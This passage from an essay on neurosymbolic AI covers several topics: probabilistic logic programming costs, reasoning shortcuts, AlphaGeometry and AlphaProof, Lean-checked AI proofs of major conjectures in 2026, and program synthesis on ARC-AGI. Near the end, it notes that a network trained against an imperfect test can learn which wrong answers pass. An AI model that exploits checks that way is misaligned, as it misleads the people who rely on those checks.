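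These figures describe models from 2023, and current models surely translate far better. But whichever model does the translating, a sound solver, like a proof checker, guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formulas, not that the formulas match the original problem. If a model overlooks a changed detail in a familiar riddle while translating it, as some models did when answering Humanity's First Exam, the solver receives formulas that are consistent but describe the wrong riddle.

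### Planning above perception

In robotics, Belle and Marcus note, the high-level control layer is often a logical system that works largely independently of the networks below it. For example, a robot may have to put a cup away in a cupboard. A vision network turns the camera image into facts: the cup is on the table, the cupboard is closed, and the hand is empty. A logical planner receives these facts and has a list of possible actions, each with its requirements and effects. Putting the cup in the cupboard requires holding the cup and having the door open, and opening the door requires a free hand. The planner searches for a sequence that meets every requirement and finds that the robot must open the door before it picks up the cup. Controllers, which may also be learned, then carry out each movement.

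This arrangement is easy to inspect, and engineers can replace the vision network without changing the planner. However, it discards information about the network's confidence. If the network assigns a 90% probability to the door being closed, the planner usually receives only "closed", and its plan may fail if the door is open. The robot can look again after each action and make a new plan, but this helps only if the vision network detects the problem.

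The planner is also limited by its vocabulary. If it has no symbol for "full of coffee", it has no basis for rejecting a plan that tips the cup on its side. Because the planner is separate from the vision network, a failed plan is not used to train that network the way a wrong sum is used to train the digit reader. Van Krieken observes that networks are straightforward to combine with symbolic programs once they have learned to recognise every relevant symbol, but that for complex problems this learning takes a lot of labelled data.

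### The cost of exact reasoning

Learning from sums can take DeepProbLog a lot of computation, because to find the probability of a sum it has to account for every combination of digits that could produce it. Two single digits have 100 combinations, and two N-digit numbers have 10²ᴺ, so two four-digit numbers have 100 million. DeepProbLog saves work by compiling the combinations into a compact diagram that shares repeated parts, but building the diagram can itself take too long. Computing such probabilities is #P-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

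In *DPNL*, Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly reasoning time grows. Their own exact method fixes a few values at a time and drops any branch that can no longer succeed, so it doesn't have to list every combination. When it checks a Sudoku grid, for example, it rejects the grid as soon as two cells in a row match, whatever the remaining cells contain. The times below are the average seconds of reasoning per training example for adding two numbers of the given length.

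| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, exact | 0.48 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 0.03 | 0.48 | 6.1 | timed out |
| DPNL, stopped early | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.9 |
| A-NeSI, learned approximation | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

DPNL is 16 times as fast as DeepProbLog on two-digit numbers, but each extra digit multiplies its running time by 13 to 16, so it takes about as long on three digits as DeepProbLog does on two. Even with a factor of 13, eight digits would take about two days per training example.

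Approximation avoids much of this computation. DPNL can stop early and report a range that is certain to contain the true probability. A-NeSI, which van Krieken helped develop, trains a second network to estimate the result of the reasoning. It hardly slows down because this learned component takes over part of the reasoning, but A-NeSI gives no bound on its error. On sums of eight-digit numbers, DPNL got 72% right and A-NeSI got 70%, although DPNL's results varied widely between runs.

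A better description of the problem can also help. People add long numbers one column at a time and carry, so they never consider all the digits together. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) reports that for two-digit numbers, this method needs the probabilities of 22 basic statements instead of 199 (one for each possible total). *DeepProofLog* (2025) uses the same idea. Addition therefore doesn't have to cause the explosion, but a person had to know the column method and write it into the program, and few problems outside arithmetic have such a convenient shortcut.

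*Casper* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026), the largest exact system so far, adds a final layer that goes through a network's outputs in order. For each output, the layer picks the most probable value that is compatible with the rules and the choices already made. The system handled sums of 1,024 digits, while the other exact methods tested timed out at 16. But its training used full supervision, so it did not have to work out the digits from the totals alone.

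A system can also obey the rules of addition and still get the answer wrong. A network that reads 99.5% of digits correctly will read all 1,024 correctly only about 0.6% of the time. Another test asked for the route with the lowest total weight across a 30-by-30 map from a video game. An ordinary network drew a valid route on 6% of the maps. With Casper, every route was valid, but only 12% had the lowest total weight.

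Most of the benefit came from correcting the network's answers, and there was little sign that the network had learned anything from the rules. On smaller maps, the full system found the lowest-cost route 78.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when the layer was added only after training. A network trained with the layer and then tested without it did no better than one that had never had it. The method is also hard to scale, because the time needed to prepare the rules grows exponentially with the number of earlier choices that a single later choice can depend on.

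### Right answers from wrong symbols

A system that learns from final answers can also get every training answer right while misreading the symbols. Suppose the training data for adding images of digits contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. But it can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, because 3 + 2 is still 5 and 3 + 3 is still 6. Its loss is then zero, so further training won't correct the misreading. Given images of 3 and 4, it will add 2 and 3 and answer 5 instead of 7.

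Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. In the example, the network could read 2 as any digit from 0 to 5 and adjust 3 and 4 to match, which gives six perfect solutions, only one of them intended. One more sum, 2 + 2 = 4, would rule out the other five. The full digit-addition task, which is the standard benchmark, is unusually good at ruling out shortcuts because it pairs every digit with 0, which fixes the value of each one. That is why systems can learn to read digits from sums.

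More data does not always help. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving system with the rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights will still stop whenever it should, even if the training data include every combination of the two. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive at pedestrians. Checking the original car's decisions would not have revealed the fault. The car's explanations would also have been wrong, because it would have reported a red light when it stopped for a pedestrian.

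This weakens two common arguments for hybrids, that people can inspect a hybrid's reasoning and that a hybrid can reuse learned concepts under new rules. Both arguments depend on the symbols meaning what their names suggest. The problem does not affect someone who only wants correct answers under the original rules and conditions. Developers can reduce it by labelling some of the concepts directly or by training on several tasks that share them. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to do this reliably without much labelling, and argue that changing the architecture alone will not solve it.

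### Where the symbols and rules come from

In all the digit and driving examples, a person chose the concepts and wrote down how they relate. *Taxonomic Networks* (2025) calls this reliance on hand-built knowledge a widely recognised limitation of symbolic AI. Adding a neural network does not automatically remove it. The network recognises a 3, but someone still has to specify that there are ten digits and define addition.

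Researchers have automated parts of this work. *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (Gibaut, Grassiotto and colleagues, 2023) describes a question-answering system, built by Jiayuan Mao, that learns to recognise colours, shapes and spatial relations from pictures with questions and answers, so nobody has to label the objects. Rules can be partly learned too. Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog the outline of a sorting program and the meaning of the missing step, which was deciding when to swap two numbers. DeepProbLog learned to make that decision from short lists and then sorted lists of 64 numbers without error. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) adds that a system can revise its rules during training when the data contradict them.

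The second premise, that symbolic components supply what networks lack, therefore holds best in closed domains such as arithmetic or Sudoku, where people can list the relevant concepts and state the rules. In these domains, a hybrid can be much more dependable than a network alone. In a household or a research laboratory, people keep encountering things that are not on the list. Each addition to the list may multiply the computation needed for exact reasoning, and each new rule may reveal that the network learned a concept wrongly under the old rules.

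Language models are the most promising way around the list of predicates, since they can invent suitable ones for each new problem, as GPT-4 did for Karen and her television habits. But then the learned component determines which symbols are used and how well they match the world, and its unreliability was a main reason for adding logic. To reach general intelligence by this route, a system would need to detect when a description is wrong even if everything derived from it is valid.

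## Learned proposers with symbolic checkers

Some hybrid systems work well even though their learned component is usually wrong. A network proposes an answer, and a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, accepts or rejects it regardless of the network's confidence. In mathematics, the answer may be a whole proof or a single step. If the checker rejects the answer, the network proposes another. Developers can add accepted answers to the network's training data, which improves its later proposals and helps it solve harder problems.

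### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose one attempt in 100 is right and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the system finds a right answer with probability of about 0.993. If training on accepted answers then raises the network's success rate to one in 20, the system needs only 98 attempts to reach the same probability.

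However, the attempts have to be independent. If a network makes the same mistake every time, another 499 tries will not help. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on Humanity's First Exam were repeated mistakes of this kind.

Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If 100 out of 10,000 attempts are right, the checker accepts those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. On a harder problem, where one attempt in 10,000 is right, the same checker accepts about 100 wrong answers for every right one. Extra attempts do not improve that ratio, and training on the accepted answers teaches the network to produce more wrong ones.

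Proof checkers come very close to the ideal. Most recent work uses Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, one writes a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A small program called the kernel verifies that the function does this. For longer proofs, people usually write tactics, which are short commands that build such functions. They usually also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

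### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems like those at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its symbolic component is a deduction engine that applies rules such as "if AB is parallel to CD, and CD to EF, then AB is parallel to EF" until nothing new follows. The engine also turns facts about angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations and solves them together. For instance, it deduces that b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d.

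The engine cannot add anything to the diagram, but many proofs need an extra point. For example, to show that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, it helps to add D, the midpoint of BC. The line AD splits the triangle into two smaller ones with matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. There are infinitely many possible points, so the system cannot try them all. AlphaGeometry's language model suggests one, the engine deduces everything it can from the new diagram, and the two take turns until the engine reaches the conclusion or the system stops without a proof. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong, because the engine carries out all the deductions.

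The engine also produced the training data. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and had the engine derive what it could from each. They then traced every conclusion back to the points its proof required. Some of those points weren't needed to state the conclusion, so they served as examples of useful points to add. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included an added point. The language model learned from these without using any human proofs.

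Trinh and colleagues tested the parts separately on 30 olympiad problems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Deduction rules alone | 7 |
| Wu's method, an older algebraic technique | 10 |
| Deduction rules and algebra (the full engine) | 14 |
| Full engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with points from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

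The trained network therefore added 11 problems to what the engine could solve alone, but only seven to what it could solve with hand-written rules for choosing points. The gap was smaller on 231 generally easier problems, where the engine solved 98.7% with the network and 92.2% with the hand-written rules. Suggestions from GPT-4, a general language model, added only one problem to what the engine could solve alone. The network solved only 21 problems when it had not first trained on the engine's ordinary deductions, apparently because learning what the engine can do without extra points helps it suggest better ones.

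Later work made the symbolic side look stronger. Wu's method, from the 1970s, describes points by coordinates and turns a theorem into polynomial equations. In principle it can decide all 30 problems, but the calculations can become enormous. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues found that the method solved 15 of them, rather than the ten reported earlier. Combined with deduction rules and algebra similar to AlphaGeometry's, it solved 21 on an ordinary laptop, with five minutes per problem and no neural network. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27.

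*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) went further and dropped the network. Its system, HAGeo, picks extra points by simple rules and also reaches gold-medal level. These points include midpoints, reflections, and intersections of lines and circles, according to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaGeometry is therefore good evidence that a network can learn to make useful proposals, but it does little to show that olympiad geometry requires one.

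The method does not transfer easily either. AlphaGeometry's formal language could express only 75% of the olympiad's geometry problems, and it excluded inequalities, for example. Trinh and colleagues say that a new field would need a formal description of its objects, a way to generate random starting conditions, a strong symbolic engine, and a procedure for tracing conclusions back to what they depend on. They say that in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, even the formal descriptions were at an early stage.

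### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, replaced the geometry engine with Lean, which can express almost any branch of mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that takes the current state of a proof as input, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and spends more time on the promising branches. The system loses one point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs.

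The network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. Further training required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Many translations did not match the original, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement to prove or disprove. Mistranslation was a serious weakness in Logic-LM, which had to answer the original question.

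AlphaProof then attempted the problems and trained on whatever Lean accepted, including disproofs. This took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days, or about 80,000 chip-days. The training also helped with other problems. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems outside geometry with a short search, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more searching. The network had evidently learned much of what it could from Lean's checks.

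For very hard problems, AlphaProof repeats the training process on a small scale. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and learns from attempting them before returning to the original. It solved 43.7% of the past olympiad problems with 12 chip-hours of search per problem, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of this extra training. It was much weaker in combinatorics, where it solved 20.3%, than in number theory, where it solved 75.7%.

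At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. This version had a language model based on Google's Gemini and an engine about 100 times as fast as its predecessor's, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each solution, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

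When a problem required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. In both of the 2024 systems, the symbolic component supplied the experience from which the networks learned and eliminated bad ideas during the search, in addition to checking finished proofs. Belle and Marcus reasonably count the two systems among the main successes of neurosymbolic AI.

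### Gold without a formal engine

At the 2025 olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Gemini earned gold-medal scores without using Lean. Each solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit, for 35 points. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and people graded them. The paper by Hubert and colleagues still describes the olympiad as out of reach for language models, a statement that was already out of date when the paper appeared that November.

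These results show that a system can find olympiad-level proofs without a formal checker, but they reveal less about training. Hubert and colleagues note that developers commonly check a language model's work by comparing its final answers with known solutions. This is also a checker, though a crude one, because a faulty argument can end in the right number. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said at the time that olympiad proofs required going beyond training on clear-cut, verifiable rewards. If so, some of the ability came from less exact feedback, but neither company published enough detail to show how much.

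### The mathematics of 2026

By late 2026 the informal approach had spread from competitions to research. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), mathematician Kevin Buzzard's guide to interpreting such proofs.

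More than half of the manuscripts therefore had no formal proof attached, which suggests that the model often didn't need one. But the next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which showed the value of checking. None of the three had Lean code. For most of the others, outsiders cannot tell whether Lean guided the search or was used only afterwards, because OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs.

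The Lean code attached to a manuscript does not always state the main theorem, either. Buzzard counts about 38 cases out of 290 in which it does not, in a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). One manuscript settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, 2026, and put it into Lean the next day. The dates show that Lean confirmed the proof but did not find it. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle.

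Other results followed the same order. In August, Claude set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and instead found a weaker result on the same subject. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians then examined the work while Claude and another colleague formalised it. In July, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, the 1939 conjecture that certain polynomial maps always have a polynomial inverse. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. A counterexample like this needs no Lean proof, because anyone with algebra software can check the formula directly.

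Checkers still help with discovery. George Tsoukalas and colleagues built an agent in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean verifies each step. It solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). But using a checker is now one option among several. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

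A formal proof written after an informal one may also differ from it. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, from September, shows that the equations can "blow up", or predict that a fluid reaches infinite speed. Scientific American reported that the company had certified the proof in Lean. However, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean proof establishes the theorem it states, but it does not confirm the written argument.

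### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it, some 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. There was no readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

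The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after four checks. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, which rules out a proof that redefines its terms. Several separately written checkers also accepted the complete proof.

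The last check guards against errors in Lean itself, whose kernel was found to contain a bug earlier in the year. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) also replayed every file through Lean's kernel and used another program to check the 1.48 million definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) lists further checks, including a check that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

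The main ideas seem to have come from ordinary mathematical work. Alpöge steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and Claude found many of the steps from there. Nobody has published a record of how often Lean rejected a step that then had to be repaired. This probably happened many times in an argument this long, so Lean may have influenced the final proof as well as verified it.

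It certainly determined how quickly people could accept the result. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's draft of a different proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo had written its 940 pages without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Even in its written form, the Lean proof was more than 200 times as long as a typical book, yet certifying it took a day.

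Once a proof is in Lean, people can also rewrite it without fear of breaking it. Luke Sernau and collaborators have cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version has passed several independent checks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Understanding the proof takes longer, and Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses in its November 22 version.

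### Where no reliable checker exists

Mathematics suits this method unusually well. Once people have agreed on a formal statement, whether a proof of it is correct doesn't depend on the outside world, and a computer can check millions of attempts with little computation. Choosing a formal statement that captures the intended claim is harder. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ in difficulty. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the informal claim.

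A claim in physics must also be true of the physical world. VentureBeat contrasts the Riemann proof with an 83-page theory of quantum gravity that a physicist developed with GPT-6 Astra, also in November. Physicists still dispute the theory. Lean could in principle check the derivations in such a paper, but only observation can show whether gravity behaves as the theory describes.

Observations and experiments are slower and less reliable than proof checkers. Suppose that one in 100 candidate drugs works, and that a clinical trial detects every good drug but also passes 5% of the useless ones. Only about one in six of the drugs that pass will work. Each trial may take years, so a system cannot run another million of them. A network trained to pass an imperfect test can also learn which wrong answers get through. The checker will then accept a larger share of that network's wrong answers than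 of ordinary mistakes.

Some tasks have no obvious test. Lean can determine whether a theorem follows from the axioms, but not whether it is interesting or which new concepts would make a subject easier to understand. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while researchers also have to invent new ones, and they leave mathematical taste as an open question. In this respect, most of what people do at work is closer to research than to an olympiad problem.

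Learned components may be able to judge some of it. The AI readers that found problems in Masullo's manuscript had no formal version to work from, and nobody had an answer key for its argument. But a learned checker may miss the same errors as the proposer, and then it will accept the proposer's wrong answers. It is not yet clear how far success on checkable problems improves performance on the rest.

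Some people think that progress on checkable problems is enough to cause runaway self-improvement. In a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. This could happen even if the gains didn't carry over to untestable domains, but it requires tests that track real improvement. Researchers can easily measure whether a program runs faster, but they have no generally accepted test of whether a system has become more intelligent.

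## Program synthesis and tests of learning new tasks

François Chollet based his ARC-AGI puzzles on an argument about what learned networks lack, and the same argument led him to propose a hybrid in which a network guides a search for short programs. The ARC-AGI scores are therefore also evidence about the first two premises, that networks lack something and that symbolic components supply it.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

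*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills and gives a formula for it. The formula divides the difficulty of generalising to each task by the prior knowledge and experience the system used, then averages the result over many tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand, the faster learner is more intelligent by this measure.

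Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it measures knowledge and difficulty by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no procedure can find in general. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. Each puzzle in its first two versions shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rules use only basic concepts such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that specialised knowledge gives no advantage. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be correct for an answer to count.

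Chollet objects that neural networks interpolate. Training fits a smooth curve to the examples in a space with very many dimensions, and the network answers a new question by finding a point on that curve. A curve fitted to the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10 will give a good estimate for 4.5 but may be far off for 50. The program "multiply the number by itself" is right for both. Programs can also be recombined. Someone with one procedure that finds the largest object and another that turns an object red can join them to turn the largest object red, without any new examples.

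Lake and Baroni's transformer shows that this contrast is too simple. It learned new grammars from a few examples because it had practised on thousands of others, so a network that only interpolates between kinds of problem can still solve new problems. The transformer's failure on longer sequences fits Chollet's argument better.

Programs also have the disadvantage that a small change may alter their output completely. Training can improve a network through many small adjustments, but a computer usually has to search for a program that works. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns* reports that Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started Ndea in early 2025 to make this search faster with deep learning. By April 2026 Chollet was describing a more radical aim. In a podcast clip posted by Ndea, he presented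 the company's method, "Symbolic Descent", as an alternative to deep learning itself. The name echoes gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. ARC Prize's *Results* lists no scores for an Ndea system from June to November 2026.

### Searching for a program

Program synthesis means searching for a program that fits given examples or meets a specification. In the puzzle below, each number stands for a colour and 0 for an empty cell.

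```
Example 1               Example 2

1 0 0      0 0 0        1 0 0      0 0 0
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0        0 2 0  ->  0 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 1        0 0 0      0 2 1
```

Suppose the available operations include rotating the grid by 180 degrees, mirroring it from left to right, and dropping every coloured cell to the bottom of its column. The search starts with one-step programs. Rotation fits the first example but leaves the 2 in the centre in the second, so the search rejects it. The search later reaches the two-step program "drop, then mirror". In the second example, dropping the cells gives a bottom row of 1 2 0, and mirroring turns that into 0 2 1, which is correct.

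Neither example has two coloured cells in the same column, so the examples don't show whether falling cells stack up or whether each moves to the bottom row and replaces whatever is there. Both rules fit the examples, but they give different answers if the test grid has two coloured cells in one column. As *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) points out, a program that reproduces every example can still fail the test. The examples are therefore a much weaker check than Lean, which involves no guessing about unseen cases.

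Longer programs are much harder to find. With 20 operations, there are 400 two-step programs and 64 million six-step programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need about a minute to test all the six-step programs and almost four months to test all the ten-step ones. Real operations also need details, such as which colour to change or which object to move. If these details raise the number of choices at each step to 200, there are 64 trillion six-step programs, and testing them would take two years.

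A learned guide can shorten the search. It takes the examples as input and gives each operation a probability, and the search tries the most probable programs first. Suppose it gives the correct operation a probability of one half at each of six steps. The correct program then has a probability of (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, at most 64 programs can have a probability that high, so the search needs no more than 64 attempts instead of up to 64 million. A poor guide can waste time by putting the correct program near the end of the list, but the search still rejects every program that does not fit the examples.

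Language models can write whole programs at once. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt sampled many Python programs per puzzle from GPT-4o and kept those that reproduced the examples. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that Gemini Pro 3.1 wrote correct programs for 361 of 392 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with only five samples per puzzle. The model was helped by five solved puzzles in the prompt and a human-designed language of grid operations. The puzzles had also been public since 2019, so they may have been in its training data.

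### DreamCoder's growing library

A system can also make its search easier by inventing new operations. The standard early example is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021. It starts with a set of problems and a few basic operations, then repeats three steps. First, it searches for programs that solve the problems, using a neural network to guide the search. Second, it looks for pieces that recur in the successful programs and adds a piece to its library of operations if this reduces the combined length of the library and the programs. Third, it trains the network on the problems it has solved and on problems it invents by running random programs built from the library.

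Suppose a four-step sequence recurs often enough to be added to the library as a single operation. A six-step program that contains the sequence then has only three steps, and 21 operations allow only 9,261 programs of that length. But the number of six-step programs rises from 64 million to about 86 million, so any program that does not use the new operation is harder to find. The addition therefore helps only if solutions to later problems use it.

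DreamCoder built new library functions out of ones it had already learned. On problems about lists of numbers, for example, it combined simpler learned functions into one that finds the nth-largest number. It could then sort a list with a short program that called this function repeatedly. The same program would have been far too long to find by search if written in the original operations.

This is a small working example of what the fifth premise requires, because each improvement made later ones easier. DreamCoder extended its library and trained its guide, but it could not change the problems, the search procedure or the method for choosing new operations, all of which people had supplied.

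### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first version of ARC-AGI has 1,000 puzzles, most of which take one or two steps of reasoning. During the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The best open-source entry, by a team called the ARChitects, scored 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights using a puzzle's examples before solving it. In December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 82.8% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles for $6,677, or about $17 per puzzle, according to Willison (2024). It reached 91.5% with more computing power, and Vahdati and colleagues put the cost of its most expensive setting at $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle.

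ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle, and later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones. Its designers also removed puzzles that a brute-force search could solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the often-quoted human score of 100% means only that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. The average person scored 60%.

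The winning entry in the 2025 competition, NVARC, scored 24.03% at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) describes it as a combination of two kinds of neural network, one of which uses test-time training. Among the other entries, CompressARC trains a tiny network on a single puzzle with no other data, the Tiny Recursive Model repeatedly revises its own answer, and SOAR has a language model write programs and then trains the model on its own search attempts. Another entry, from the company Poetiq, put Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that tests and revises candidate solutions. In a separate project, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*).

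| System | Main method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Network trained on one puzzle | 20–34% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Small network | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Small network | 44% | 7% |
| SOAR | Language model that writes programs | 52% | – |
| NVARC | Networks with test-time training | – | 24% |
| Poetiq, about $30 per puzzle | Language model in a revision loop | – | 54% |
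| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose model | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General-purpose model | 98.5% | 95.8% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

Vahdati and colleagues reviewed 82 approaches as of February 2026. They found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for program synthesis, neurosymbolic and purely neural systems, and concluded that all three share a fundamental weakness in compositional generalisation. This is a problem for the second premise, because if symbolic components supplied the ability to combine rules, the scores of systems that used them should have fallen less on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine more rules.

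Results varied widely around the average, however. The small networks in the table scored at least five times lower on the second version, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only about a quarter of its score. Such a drop could also occur without a special weakness in composition, because any method that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve about half of all two-step puzzles and a quarter of all four-step puzzles. If reliability was the problem, more reliable models should have closed the gap.

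By November 2026, the drop in GPT-6.2 Astra's score between the two versions was less than three percentage points. Vahdati and colleagues had asked whether the enormous computing power behind such gains was merely masking the reasoning gap, since competition entries on limited hardware still scored 24% or less. The 2026 competition largely answered that question. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set without internet access, and that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system reached 91.25%.

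One of the top-ranked systems of 2026, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), used program synthesis. Its language-model agents separately write and test programs, then another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors and a 12-hour limit. But it relied on an open language model with 176 billion parameters, heavily compressed to fit the hardware. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

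Familiarity with the benchmark may also have raised scores. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the correct ARC colours although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This strongly suggests that its training data included many such puzzles. ARC Prize believes that this familiarity helps models solve hidden puzzles too, but doesn't know by how much. Under Chollet's definition, practice on similar puzzles counts as experience, so the same score indicates less intelligence in a model that has had such practice.

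### AlexNot and the combined score

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests whether learning from a few examples requires a neural network by running AlexNot, a system without one, on ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the examples, meaning a short program that makes few errors. It keeps a population of candidate programs, varies them and retains the better ones. Hand-written detectors for patterns such as objects and movement suggest where to search, in place of a learned guide.

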